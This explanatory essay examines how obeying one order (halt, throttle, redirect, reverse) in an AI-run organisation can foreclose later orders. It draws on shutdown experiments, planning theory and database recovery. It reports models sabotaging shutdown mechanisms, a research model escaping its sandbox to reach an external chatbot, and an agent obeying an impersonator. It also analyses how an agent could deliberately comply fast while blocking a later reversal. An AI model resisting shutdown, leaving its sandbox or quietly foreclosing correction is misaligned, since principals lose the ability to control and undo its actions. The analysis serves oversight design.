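# How fast compliance with one kind of order can foreclose compliance with another

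## What are halt, throttle, redirect and reverse orders, and how is obedience to them measured?

People who direct an organisation run by AI agents can order it to stop (halt), slow down (throttle), do something else from now on (redirect) or undo what it has done (reverse). Complying quickly with one order can make a later one impossible to carry out, or much slower or costlier. This effect is called foreclosure.

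In April 2026, Andon Labs, a startup that tests whether AI can run real businesses, opened a café in Stockholm and gave an AI agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full operational authority, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Many Swedish suppliers ask for BankID, a digital identity that an AI agent cannot hold. Rather than look for the cheapest electricity, Mona signed a three-year fixed-price contract with the utility Vattenfall, according to Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026). If Andon Labs had told Mona to stop that same evening, Mona might have stopped within seconds, which is perfect obedience when measured by time alone. The café would still have had the contract, and with Mona switched off, somebody else would have had to find it, work out why it existed and negotiate a way out.

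### Who gives the orders, and to what

A principal is a person or body entitled to give the organisation orders. This is usually an owner or a board, but it can be a public authority. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill that was still in committee when The Next Web (2026) covered it in September, would let the homeland security secretary order the shutdown of a model. The definition includes entitlement because an agent can be very obedient to someone who has no right to command it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's.

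An AI-run organisation is a firm, agency or military unit in which AI agents make and carry out most decisions. Researchers use similar terms more loosely. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) applies its label to systems of several cooperating agents, while *From Skills to Talent* (2026) describes something closer to a company, where tasks pass from a chief executive down to the agents that do the work. An organisation's structure matters because orders have to pass through it. In *MiniCorp* (2026), a simulated firm of AI agents, the quality engineer can detect and diagnose a defect, but only the supply chain department can put the lot on hold. A principal who told the quality engineer to hold the lot would have to wait for the message to reach that department.

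A halt order tells the organisation to stop acting. A throttle order lets it keep acting, but at a lower rate or volume. A redirect order gives it a new goal or plan. A reverse order tells it to undo the effects of past actions. Much of the difficulty in reversing comes from commitments, which are actions that bind the organisation to others, such as signing a contract or sending a payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run continuously, observes that an agent often cannot literally undo the effects of such actions, because it does not own them.

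### An AI-run wholesaler

An invented firm makes the differences easier to see. An AI-run wholesaler places 1,000 purchase orders of $1,000 each over a five-day week. At an even pace that is 200 a day, and $1 million for the week. It can cancel any of them within 24 hours of placing it; after that, the supplier can hold it to the deal. It also keeps a log of what it ordered and why. (To keep two kinds of order apart, "purchase" will mean what the wholesaler sends to its suppliers, and "order" what its principals send to the wholesaler.)

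By the close of business on Wednesday, the wholesaler has made 600 purchases. It can still cancel the 200 it made that day, but it is bound by the 400 from Monday and Tuesday, worth $400,000. It plans to make another 400 on Thursday and Friday. The principals now send an order. What would count as obeying it?

A halt order is obeyed only if everything that could still act stops. Stopping the purchasing agent is not enough. Perez points out that scheduled jobs and messages that have gone out can outlive the system that created them, so whoever stops the system has to deal with those too. Thursday's purchases, for example, may be in a queue that goes out automatically at nine in the morning. Engineers at NVIDIA have met the same problem on a much smaller scale, inside the servers that run AI agents (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Serving a Revisable World*). When a user changes an instruction,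 the server typically aborts the old request and submits a new one, but the old run's buffered output and outstanding work can still take effect. Their system, RETIRE, first revokes the old run's authority to publish anything and only then cleans up after it. The wholesaler's halt succeeds if no purchase goes out after it from any source, regardless of the 600 purchases already made.

A throttle order needs a unit and a period, such as "at most 50 purchases a day" or "at most $50,000 a day", because compliance with "slow down" can't be checked. Those two limits are equivalent as long as every purchase costs $1,000. A rate also takes time to observe. An auditor who finds 20 purchases by ten o'clock on Thursday can't yet tell whether the wholesaler has complied with the daily limit. A throttle order might have helped at the Stockholm café, where, according to Ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, Mona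 spent about $38,000 in the first months against revenue of $9,000, and bought 120 eggs even though the café had no stove. Andon Labs instead moved Mona to a different AI model, which began ordering less. Compliance with a throttle order could have been measured by weekly spending.

Obedience to a redirect order is measured by the choices made after it. Suppose the principals tell the wholesaler to switch from garden furniture to heaters. Its purchases on Thursday will show whether it has switched. Some purchases, such as extension cables, fit either plan, so the reason recorded in the log is needed to tell which plan they served. Garden furniture bought on Monday, before the order, doesn't affect the result, however much of it is still on its way.

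### Why a reversal needs a test of the world

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an AI agent's state at time *t* into a pair, (*E*, *W*). *E* is the agent's context, beliefs and accumulated information, which a programmer can always roll back by cutting the context short. *W* is what the agent has changed in the outside world, and whether anyone can roll that back depends on which actions the agent took. If a purchasing agent has made 600 purchases since Monday morning, restoring its memory to that point does not carry out an order to reverse them. The purchases still stand, and the agent has lost track of them.

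*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exactly reversing an action by an AI agent that uses software tools. A full record of the prior state must exist. Whoever restores that state must already have the authority to do so without another person's help. No outside party can have seen, received or acted on the change. The wholesaler's log partly meets the first requirement. Only Wednesday's 200 purchases meet the second, because the wholesaler needs the supplier's consent to reverse the other 400. Read strictly, all 600 fail the third, because a supplier has received every one of them and may have started packing.

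The realistic goal for a trading firm is therefore often a compensating action, which makes up for an effect that nobody can exactly undo, and exact restoration is the wrong standard for most of what the firm does. Cancelling a purchase is a cheap compensating action that most principals would accept as an undo. Returning the goods, reselling them or paying the supplier for a release costs more. An honest report on "undo this week's buying" would therefore need at least two figures, the 200 purchases cancelled and the number of the other 400 compensated, along with the cost of compensating them.

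In controlled experiments on files, Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a saved copy of a whole file brought back the starting text perfectly, but also erased any edits someone else had made after the agent. Undoing an agent's actions is therefore different from returning to an earlier state when other people have made changes too, as they usually have in a business. A fair test of a reverse order checks that the work that should remain is intact, as well as that the agent's changes are gone.

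### Latency, completeness and persistence

Three measures apply to all four orders. Latency is the time from an order to compliance with it. Completeness is the share of the order that gets carried out. Persistence is how long compliance lasts without the principals repeating the order.

All three measures can come from a single curve. Let *C*(*t*) be the share of the order that the organisation is complying with *t* hours after receiving it. Completeness is the height the curve reaches, and persistence is how long it stays there. Latency is the time it takes to reach an agreed height, so it depends on the height chosen. Suppose the principals tell the wholesaler on Wednesday evening to cancel that day's 200 purchases. It cancels 190 in the first minute and the last ten on Thursday afternoon. Its latency is one minute if 95% counts as compliance and most of a day if only 100% does.

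Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built a working version of such a curve for redirects, using single AI agents that navigate websites. They took 165 tasks on sites such as a shop, a forum and a map, and had a simulated user interrupt about 60% of the way through to add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a detail. They then counted actions:

SR(*k*) = (1/*N*) Σ 1[τᵢ ≤ *k*]

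*N* is the number of attempts, and τᵢ is the number of actions the agent needed after the interruption in attempt *i* to reach the revised goal. The bracket equals 1 if that number is *k* or less and 0 otherwise, so SR(*k*) is the share of attempts that succeed within *k* actions. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 50% by the tenth action and only 55% by the thirtieth. Mistral Large 3 ended at roughly 23%. The early climb reflects latency and the plateau reflects completeness, though across many attempts rather than within one order. For most models, control agents that never received a correction almost never met the corrected goal, so meeting that goal shows that the agent took in the change.

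These models are from late 2025, and newer ones would presumably score higher. The method is more worth keeping than the scores, but it has gaps. The count stops at success, so it doesn't measure persistence. The interruptions also never invalidated progress already made, so no agent had to undo anything. Even "retraction" in this benchmark means dropping a detail from the request.

Persistence is easy to forget, but an order that was carried out perfectly can still be undone later. The wholesaler cancels a purchase of heaters on Wednesday, and on Friday an automatic restocking routine buys them again because stock is low. Completeness is a share, so it cannot exceed 100% and doesn't capture actions that go beyond the order. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users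 by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Anthropic complied fully, but users the order did not cover also lost access, and a principal who cares about that has to record it separately.

### Why speed gets the attention

Latency can be measured with two timestamps. Measuring completeness requires an inventory of everything the organisation was doing, and measuring persistence requires waiting to see whether compliance lasts. Latency is the easiest of the three to measure, so it is unsurprising that AI companies publish targets in minutes and seconds.

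OpenAI expects its staff to pause any research activity that its monitoring has flagged unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In September 2026, a research model reached an external chatbot through a gap in its sandbox. The monitoring caught it and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but according to NDTV nobody shut the run down until about two and a half hours later. In November the company introduced a central stopping system, which OpenAI's *Control Room* says ends model output at most 35 seconds after a stop instruction. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the system refuses a job's later requests for model output but does not undo what the job has already written or sent. The underlying process may also keep running without the model, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

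Measuring how long an agent takes to obey is useful for more than convenience, because delay can be a sign of resistance. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some of the models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Those were models from 2025 in contrived situations. Perez also cites a benchmark of ordinary, harmless scenarios in which the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%, still high enough to worry a principal whose agent is slow to obey a stop order.

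But stopping properly can take time. Operators shut down a chemical plant in a set sequence because an abrupt halt can release heat and pressure that the running process controls. Machinery standards provide for both immediate and controlled stops. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, while a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A principal who measures only how long an agent takes to stop therefore cannot tell whether it is resisting the order or shutting down in an orderly way.

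### Where the evidence comes from

No published experiment appears to have measured foreclosure in a whole AI-run organisation, so the evidence has to come from systems that only partly resemble one.

Single agents run on the same models and use the same tools as groups of agents, so what they can and cannot undo is direct evidence of what a group can and cannot undo. But how they respond to an order may not predict how a group will respond. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* found this difference between groups and single agents across twelve consultancy and software tasks, and it warns that intuitions from single agents may not carry over.

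The best-developed theory of undoing actions comes from databases. *POLAR* (2026) traces it from the "saga", a 1987 design for long database transactions, to recent systems that prepare a compensating action for each step an AI agent takes and, if something fails, run those actions in reverse order. This works well for the wholesaler's own records but badly for its dealings with suppliers, who can refuse to reverse a transaction. *Always-On Agents* reviewed 435 works on continuously running agents and found that only 27 offered any rollback mechanism.

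We can learn a lot about stopping safely from machines and process plants, but nothing about contracts. Human organisations are the closest match on commitments because they have contracts, staff, creditors and regulators. But they are slower, and their staff remember what they did even without the records. A purchasing manager who is sent home still knows the next day what she bought, and can probably be reached by phone.

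Real AI-run businesses are tiny so far. Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco started with $100,000 and has three human employees, and it was down $62,000 after about four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. *MiniCorp* simulates something closer to a whole firm, in 20 runs of eight weekly periods each. In one run, the researchers told the agents in charge of the company, its advertising and its finances to tolerate short-term advertising losses in order to learn about the market. In another, they gave no such guidance. This comparison, with one run of each kind, is about as close as the published work comes to a redirect order for an entire AI-run firm.

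## When does obeying one order make another impossible?

Suppose the wholesaler's principals order a halt at five o'clock on Wednesday, and the wholesaler complies by giving up all its supplier logins, which stops purchases within seconds. At nine on Thursday the principals decide to cancel Wednesday's 200 purchases as well. The purchasing agent could have cancelled them all in a minute at no cost if the wholesaler still had its logins. Instead, a clerk has to phone the suppliers, and she manages ten calls an hour. Each purchase can be cancelled for only 24 hours, and the wholesaler had spread its purchases evenly between nine and five, so the deadline now passes for 25 of them every hour. By five o'clock the clerk has cancelled 80 purchases, and the suppliers can hold the wholesaler to the other 120, which come to $120,000.

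### Foreclosure needs a deadline and a budget

Obeying order A forecloses order B if the organisation could have carried out B within a given time and budget before it obeyed A, but cannot afterwards. The definition needs these limits because people with enough time and money can undo a surprising amount.

Let *c*(*B*, *s*, *T*) be the lowest cost at which the organisation can carry out B from state *s* within *T* hours, and count it as infinite if there is no way to do it. For a budget *K*, A forecloses B if

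*c*(*B*, *s*₀, *T*) ≤ *K* and *c*(*B*, *s*₁, *T*) > *K*

where *s*₀ is the state before the organisation obeyed A and *s*₁ is the state after. B has become slower if a longer deadline would bring the cost back within *K*, and costlier if a bigger budget would still meet the deadline. It has become impossible if no deadline and no budget would be enough. These categories depend on who is asking. Three clerks could have saved nearly all 200 purchases, so a principal with three clerks to spare would say that the halt made the cancellation costlier. A principal with one clerk would say that it made most of the cancellation impossible. Principals should therefore fix *T* and *K* before they test for foreclosure, or they can reach whichever verdict they like.

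Some options also expire on their own. Suppose the principals wait until one o'clock on Thursday to order the cancellation. By then 100 of the windows have closed, as they would have without the halt. The agent could still have cancelled the remaining 100 if it had kept its logins, but the clerk cancels only 40 before five. Of the 160 purchases that stand, waiting accounts for 100 and the halt for 60. Principals who only compare Wednesday with Thursday will blame the halt for all 160, so the definition needs one more condition: at the same later moment, the organisation could still have carried out B if nobody had given order A.

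The wholesaler could have halted without giving up every login. It could have surrendered its right to buy and kept its right to cancel, though changing the settings supplier by supplier might have taken an hour. If another way of obeying A, even a slower one, would have kept B open, then the manner of obeying foreclosed B. If every way of obeying A would have ruled out B, then the order itself foreclosed B. Suppose the principals tell the wholesaler to give up the lease on its only cold store, and a month later tell it to switch to frozen food. It has no cold store, regardless of how it ended the lease. The principals could have avoided this loss only by considering frozen food before giving the first order, whereas in the case of the logins they could have asked for a slower halt.

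### The same problem in planning software

AI researchers met this problem decades ago in classical planning, where a program works out a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before it can happen. It also adds some facts and deletes others. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, write the result of applying action *a* in state *s* as

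*a*[*s*] = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

The state after an action is the state before it, minus the facts the action deletes, plus the facts it adds. Cancelling a purchase online has the precondition "the wholesaler has a login", and giving up the logins deletes that fact.

Many planning programs track which action supplies each fact and which action needs it. An action is called a threat if it could come between those two and delete the fact. According to *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024), a plan is valid only if some action supplies every precondition and no threat remains. The program removes a threat by moving that action before the one that supplies the fact or after the one that needs it. The wholesaler, for example, would cancel before giving up its logins.

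A planning program is given all its goals before anything happens, but principals rarely know all of theirs that early. Principals who order a halt on Wednesday may not know until Thursday that they want a reversal, and by then it is too late to put the reversal first. They can only add a step that restores the missing fact, such as applying to each supplier for a new login, which takes time or money.

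Koehler and Hoffmann (2011), in *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings*, defined two relations between goals that fit these cases well. If no plan leads to B from any reachable state in which the planner has just achieved A but not yet B, the planner must achieve B first, or both at once. Obeying the order to achieve A first then rules out B, however the planner achieves A. If B can be reached from some of those states but not others, whether the planner can still achieve B depends on how it achieved A. The definition doesn't account for time or expense, so it covers only cases where B becomes impossible, not those where it becomes slower or more expensive.

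Under their other, weaker relation, it is "reasonable" to achieve B first if the only way to reach B after A is to undo A temporarily. A halt followed by a reverse order usually fits. Cancelling a purchase is an action, and a halted organisation takes none, so the principals have to lift the halt, at least for cancellations. If the halt left the logins and the log in place, lifting it takes a minute and reversal is about as difficult as it was before the halt, so the option to reverse is preserved even though the two orders conflict.

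A program that could find every such pair in advance would be useful, but Koehler and Hoffmann proved that deciding whether either relation holds is PSPACE-hard, which here means at least as hard as planning itself. Their proof builds a new problem around any given planning problem. In the new problem, achieving A puts the planner at the start of the original problem, and only solving the original makes B available. B is therefore unreachable after A exactly when the original problem has no solution, so a program that could detect whether B is unreachable could also decide whether any planning problem is solvable.

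Koehler and Hoffmann also give a quick test that detects some cases. It checks whether each action that would achieve B without undoing A needs a fact that cannot be true alongside A. If the suppliers accepted cancellations only online, every such action would need a login, and the test would put cancelling before giving up the logins. They note that most of the standard test problems of the time contained no forced orderings. Those problems did not involve suppliers or contracts, so this is weak evidence about firms.

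### Postponing a step and killing it

Petri nets, which engineers use to model systems where several things happen at once, also represent delay. A net has places that hold tokens, and steps that take tokens from some places and put tokens in others. A step is enabled when every place it draws on holds a token. Suppose the net represents the wholesaler's only cash reserve, $50,000, as one token. The wholesaler could use the money to pay to get out of purchases or to fit out its warehouse for heaters. Both steps are enabled, but taking either one disables the other.

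Theorists call a net persistent if no step can ever disable another, a sense unrelated to the persistence of compliance. Few firms could meet that standard, because most of what a firm does draws on the same money. Barylska and Ochmański (2015), in *Hierarchy of persistence with respect to the length of action's disability*, study looser versions that distinguish disabling a step, which may become possible again, from killing it, which rules it out permanently. If the wholesaler can sell some stock, collect the money and refill the reserve, then fitting out the warehouse has postponed the other payment by three steps.

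Barylska and Ochmański prove that if no step in an ordinary net ever kills another enabled step, then there is a fixed number *k*, which a program can calculate, such that no step ever postpones another by more than *k* steps. The proof relies on extra tokens never preventing a step. The result fails for nets in which some steps require a place to be empty. In the paper's example, one step postpones another by one step, then by two, then by three and so on, without ever killing it.

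Business rules can take this form. If a supplier refuses to discuss refunds while any delivery is outstanding, each new delivery postpones the refund again. An organisation under such a rule could truthfully report every month that reversal was still possible, even as new deliveries kept delaying it.

### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* approaches the problem from the actions that an agent has already taken, and sorts them into four classes:

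- An idempotent action changes nothing in the outside world. Reading a file is an example. (Programmers normally use the word for any action that has the same effect whether it happens once or twice, which includes some that do change things.)
- A reversible action has an exact inverse, as when an agent creates a file that it can delete.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but the agent can take a compensating action, such as sending a correction to an email or cancelling a ticket for a fee.
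- An irreversible action has no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. Examples are a payment that has settled and the deletion of the only copy of some data.

The paper's irreversibility principle holds that the extra work a new instruction requires depends on the class of the earlier actions that conflict with it. The proof considers each class in turn. If the conflicting action only read something, there is nothing to undo. If it has an exact inverse, the agent only has to perform that inverse. If it is compensable, it has no exact inverse, so the agent has to compensate for it, which takes extra work whatever algorithm the agent uses. If it is irreversible, such as sending an email, its effect remains and the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instruction. These limits apply even with a better model or a longer memory.

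The proof is short because the definitions contain the conclusions. The principle still directs attention to what the organisation has done rather than to how clever its agents are. One weakness is that the irreversible class includes both actions that nobody can compensate for and actions that are too expensive to compensate for, so principals with more money would class fewer actions as irreversible.

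A corollary in the paper looks doubtful. It states that if ρ is the share of an agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible, a run of *n* actions will contain on average at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions with unavoidable costs. That would follow if the agent used all its tools about equally often. But an agent that never uses its payment tool incurs no such costs from it, and the wholesaler, which uses its one purchasing tool 200 times a day, would incur them on far more than (1 − ρ)*n* actions.

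The paper tests its ideas on StreamBench, a set of three office tasks of 12 to 15 steps each: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. A single agent running on DeepSeek-V3 did the tasks with simulated tools, so no real email or payment went out. Right after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, the user sent an instruction that contradicted it. In one case, the user asked for an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner. A separate DeepSeek model then scored the result from 1 to 5.

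The researchers compared seven ways of responding, with 144 runs of each, or 1,008 in all. Their own method, the Revision Absorber, goes back to just before the earliest conflicting action, undoes or compensates what came after, and plans afresh from there. These are the main results:

| Response to the new instruction | Quality (1–5) | Completed actions wasted per run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent knew of the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
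| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Continue with the new instruction, undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the new instruction | 1.99 | 0 |

The difference in quality between the Absorber and a full restart is small enough to be due to chance, and the Absorber wasted about a fifteenth as much work. But neither came close to the agent that knew from the start.

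Selective undoing also helped less when the agent had fewer reversible tools. When every tool was idempotent or reversible, the Absorber scored 3.70, against 3.89 for the agent that knew from the start. When only half were, the Absorber scored 2.84, below both the 3.52 for the agent that knew from the start and the 2.96 for an agent that undid nothing. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the Absorber still saved work, but its quality score of 2.07 was below the 2.48 for restarting and no better than the 2.08 for ignoring the user. Both models are old, and a newer one might replan better after a rollback.

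Two further tests replaced the model with a scripted stand-in. In the first, the researchers varied when the instruction arrived. It caused no waste if it arrived before any compensable or irreversible action. If it arrived after all of them, the Absorber wasted 2.10 actions per run and a restart wasted 7.67. In the second, up to five instructions arrived in succession, and the Absorber's total waste rose only to about 2.7 actions. The second test comes close to testing foreclosure, but the researchers varied the number of instructions and not their sequence, so the result can't show whether obeying one instruction made the next one harder to obey.

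### An action can change class

StreamBench gives each tool a fixed class in advance. The wholesaler's purchases don't fit this scheme, because each one changes class when its cancellation window closes.

Faber and colleagues avoid the problem by defining reversibility relative to a set of states, such as all states in which the window is open. In their strictest version, an action is reversible in a set if one fixed sequence of actions restores the original state, whichever state in the set it was. They give the example of two actions, one that sets a flag and one that clears it. An agent can clear the flag only if it is set, so setting it again always restores the original state. But an agent can set the flag whether or not it is already set. Undoing that action means clearing the flag if it was clear before, and leaving it alone if it was already set. The flag looks the same afterwards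 in both cases, so an agent with no record of the earlier state can't reliably undo the action.

Waghmare and Sufi use five classes and define some of them differently. They add a class between compensable and irreversible for actions whose recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort. It includes changes to credentials, so giving up the supplier logins would belong there. They also treat any deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible. *Revisable by Design* classes an email to a client as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class it as irreversible, because the client may have read it. The right classification depends on whether the principals want the client to have the correct information or never to have seen the wrong information.

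The classes are also hard to apply. Waghmare and Sufi drew up a draft register of 536 tools for AI agents. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labelled 115 irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI assistance. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the register and 67 were higher. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it.

In their experiments on real software, the same action fell into different classes depending on the circumstances. In Git, a system that tracks versions of files, the standard command for undoing a commit worked in the ordinary case, but if the commit completed a merge of two versions, the command lost the markers of the merge in progress. If a colleague had made another commit since, the command removed the colleague's commit from the current version and left the agent's in place. When a browser tab with unsaved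 text in a plain text box was closed and reopened, Chromium and Firefox restored the text, but Safari did not.

Under Waghmare and Sufi's rule, a backup can move an action into the restorable class only if the software confirms the backup before acting. If the backup fails, the action returns to its original class. They did not test what happens when a good backup later expires or somebody loses access to it, and both could easily happen after a halt.

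*POLAR* comes closest to building expiry into the classes. It gives each action a reversibility score between 0 and 1, and one of its tiers covers actions that are reversible only while a stated condition holds. The wholesaler's condition would be that it placed the purchase less than 24 hours ago, and the score would drop to 0 after that. A sequence of actions gets the score of its weakest step, so one expired purchase among 200 would give the whole cancellation a score of 0, even though the wholesaler could still cancel the other 199. More seriously, POLAR checks an action just before the agent takes it. A new purchase always has its full 24 hours left then, so POLAR could approve all 600 purchases as reversible, including the 400 that were binding by Wednesday evening.

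### The twelve pairs of orders

Four kinds of order make twelve pairs, counting each direction separately. For each pair, the table gives either a likely mechanism or "None known", based on the definitions and the wholesaler's situation rather than on measured effects. Pairs marked "None known" may still have a mechanism that nobody has found.

| Obeyed first | Ordered later | Likely mechanism of foreclosure | Usual source |
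|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Throttle | Running slowly means running, and a full shutdown may have closed accounts that a restart needs | Manner of obeying |
| Halt | Redirect | The new plan needs logins, stock or suppliers that the shutdown gave up | Manner of obeying |
| Halt | Reverse | The shutdown removes records or access that undoing needs, and cancellation windows close in the meantime | Manner of obeying |
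| Throttle | Halt | The organisation meets a cap on its number of actions with a few long contracts, and deliveries continue after it stops | Manner of obeying |
| Throttle | Redirect | Long contracts tie up cash and space that the new plan needs | Manner of obeying |
| Throttle | Reverse | Large contracts are harder to cancel, or the cap slows the cancellations too | Either |
| Redirect | Halt | None known | – |
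| Redirect | Throttle | The new plan has a minimum scale, such as a supplier's minimum order | Either |
| Redirect | Reverse | The new plan uses up, or builds on, the work to be undone | Either |
| Reverse | Halt | None known | – |
| Reverse | Throttle | None known | – |
| Reverse | Redirect | Undoing gives up leases, stock or goodwill that the new plan could have used | The order itself |

A throttle order can make a reversal impossible even when no contracts are involved. If the principals limit the wholesaler to 50 messages to suppliers a day, cancelling 200 purchases takes four days. The cancellation windows close after one day, so 150 of the purchases stand. The principals can prevent this by exempting cancellations from the limit, if they anticipate the problem.

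Reversing seems to be the easiest of the four orders to make impossible. It needs records, access, time and often other people's consent, and obeying any of the other three orders can remove at least one of these. Halting needs little more than the power to stop things, which is probably why it is the later order in two of the three empty rows. A halt that arrives halfway through a reversal can leave some purchases cancelled and others not, but the organisation can still halt.

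### Accident or intent

The wholesaler's agent might have given up the logins because that was the fastest way to be sure no purchase went out, or because it expected the principals to cancel Wednesday's purchases and wanted the purchases to stand. In both cases the halt takes seconds, the log contains the same entries and the same 120 purchases survive. If an agent with either motive would give up the logins, seeing it done gives the principals no evidence about which motive their agent had. This question arises only if the agent could have obeyed the first order in a way that left the later one possible.

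Training could produce the same behaviour without any intent. If it rewarded fast stops and never measured what they destroyed, an agent could learn to stop destructively without representing any later order. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) tries to change such incentives by adding a reward for staying able to do future tasks.

Deliberate foreclosure is harder to notice than open resistance. In the experiments Perez cites, the models that sabotaged their own shutdown failed to comply with the order they were given. An agent that deliberately forecloses another order complies with the current one quickly and completely, so it gets an excellent latency score. Software that searches for ways to undo an action could even help such an agent. *POLAR* acknowledges that somebody could invert its framework to design actions that are hard to undo, although it rates the risk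 as low because its rules are open to inspection.

A hasty agent and an agent protecting its purchases behave differently when the fastest way to stop still lets the principals cancel the purchases. The hasty agent will stop that way, while the protective agent will choose a slower way that blocks the cancellation. If the fastest way also blocks cancellation, both agents will use it, so the principals cannot tell from that halt alone which kind they have.

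## How can an abrupt halt destroy what a later reversal needs?

An organisation that halts its agents abruptly can lose their working memory, its log, its logins and the time left on its deals, and it may need all of them to reverse the halt later.

### Memory, records, credentials and time

Working memory is the easiest to lose. An AI model only reads and writes text, so it needs a program around it that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and saves the conversation. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls this program a harness. Anything the harness hasn't saved when it stops is lost. Suppose a supplier told the wholesaler's purchasing agent on Wednesday afternoon that he would take back Monday's tables if he heard by noon on Thursday. If that offer was only in an unsaved part of the conversation when the harness stopped, the principals would lose the chance to return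 the tables without ever knowing they had it. Joshi also warns of a fault in which the list of files an agent has changed is empty after a restart, and anyone trying to undo those changes would start from that list.

An abrupt halt can destroy the record of why the organisation acted, which is harder to recover than the record of what it did. Suppliers can usually say what the wholesaler bought, but nobody outside the firm can say why. Suppose the agent bought 80 parasols because of a faulty weather forecast, and the principals want to cancel only those purchases. They need a record linking each purchase to the forecast. *Always-On Agents* argues that a system has to record this link when it acts. Otherwise, people who later find the forecast was wrong can't list the actions based on it.

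An organisation can lose its credentials without giving up a login. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that an agent should hold only rights that everyone above it in the chain of delegation also holds, and that these rights should expire. This limits the harm a rogue agent can do. But if principals halt the firm by removing its managing agent's access to supplier accounts, the agent below it that handles cancellations loses access too. Every agent's rights could also expire during a halt over a long weekend, even if nobody revokes them.

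A halt also loses time, because the cancellation windows keep closing while it lasts. The other losses add to the delay. If a clerk spends an hour looking for a password, another 25 purchases can no longer be cancelled.

### How databases survive a crash

Database engineers have dealt with sudden halts for decades. A well-designed database can lose power during an update and restart with every finished transaction in place and no trace of the unfinished ones.

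Restoring a database after a crash is hard because the database changes its data in memory first and copies the changes to disk later, in whatever order is convenient. When it crashes, the disk may hold part of an unfinished transaction and lack part of a finished one. Write-ahead logging solves this problem. The database writes the old and new values to a log on disk before it copies a change into its main files, and it adds an entry marking the end of a transaction before it reports that transaction as finished.

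Suppose the wholesaler's database holds two numbers, the budget left and the chairs on order. Each purchase takes $1,000 from the budget and adds 20 chairs to the order. The first purchase finishes, but the power fails during the second, after it has lowered the budget and before it has added its chairs. By chance, the disk has the budget after both deductions but a chair count from before the first purchase.

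| Moment | Budget left | Chairs on order |
|---|---|---|
| Before either purchase | $400,000 | 2,000 |
| On disk after the crash | $398,000 | 2,000 |
| After redo | $398,000 | 2,020 |
| After undo | $399,000 | 2,020 |

On restart, the database first repeats every change in the log, a step called redo, which restores the missing 20 chairs. It then looks for transactions with no end entry, finds the second purchase and puts back the old value of the budget, a step called undo. The database then contains the complete first purchase and no part of the second.

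If the database had changed the main file before writing the log, a crash between the two steps could have left a budget of $398,000 with no record that it had been $399,000. When it writes the log first, the database can stop at any instant and still undo its unfinished work. But this depends on the database controlling everything it has to restore, as it controls the numbers on its own disk.

### Sagas and compensating actions

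When a database restarts, it undoes only unfinished transactions, and some business takes days to finish. Treating a whole purchase as one transaction, from setting aside the money to receiving the goods, would lock the records involved for all that time and make other users wait for them.

In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed breaking such a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga, with other work free to run in between. The database guarantees that either every step finishes or compensating transactions amend what the finished steps did. For the wholesaler, the steps might be to set aside $1,000, send the purchase, book warehouse space and book a lorry. If no lorry is available, the system gives up the space, cancels the purchase and releases the money.

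Giving up the booking may not restore the starting position, because another agent may have turned away a delivery that needed the space while it was booked.

A halt order causes a further problem because a saga's guarantee depends on the system running again. If the wholesaler stops after sending the purchase but before booking the space, it neither finishes the saga nor compensates for it during the halt. Operators normally restart a crashed database as soon as they can, but principals who have ordered a halt may want it to last.

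### Why a log doesn't cover an email

Suppose the purchasing agent follows the write-ahead rule. It writes "about to send purchase 541" in the log, emails the supplier, and then writes "sent". If the halt comes between the two entries, the log contains only the first, and no one can tell from the log whether the email was sent.

Neither undo nor redo, the methods a database would use, is safe here. The wholesaler can't undo an email by restoring an old value on its own disk, and if it sends the email again, it may buy the goods twice. Repeating a payment could send another $1,000 out of the account.

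Better logging can't close this gap, because sending an email and writing to the wholesaler's disk are two separate steps, and a halt can always fall between them. If the agent writes the entry only after sending the email, the error is worse, because a purchase may exist with no entry at all. Write-ahead logging does provide a short list of things to check. Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, logs any action with outside effects before the action starts. After a crash, it tells the model that the outcome is unknown and that it should check before repeating the action. Joshi reports that some other harnesses don't continue until a person has acknowledged the interrupted work.

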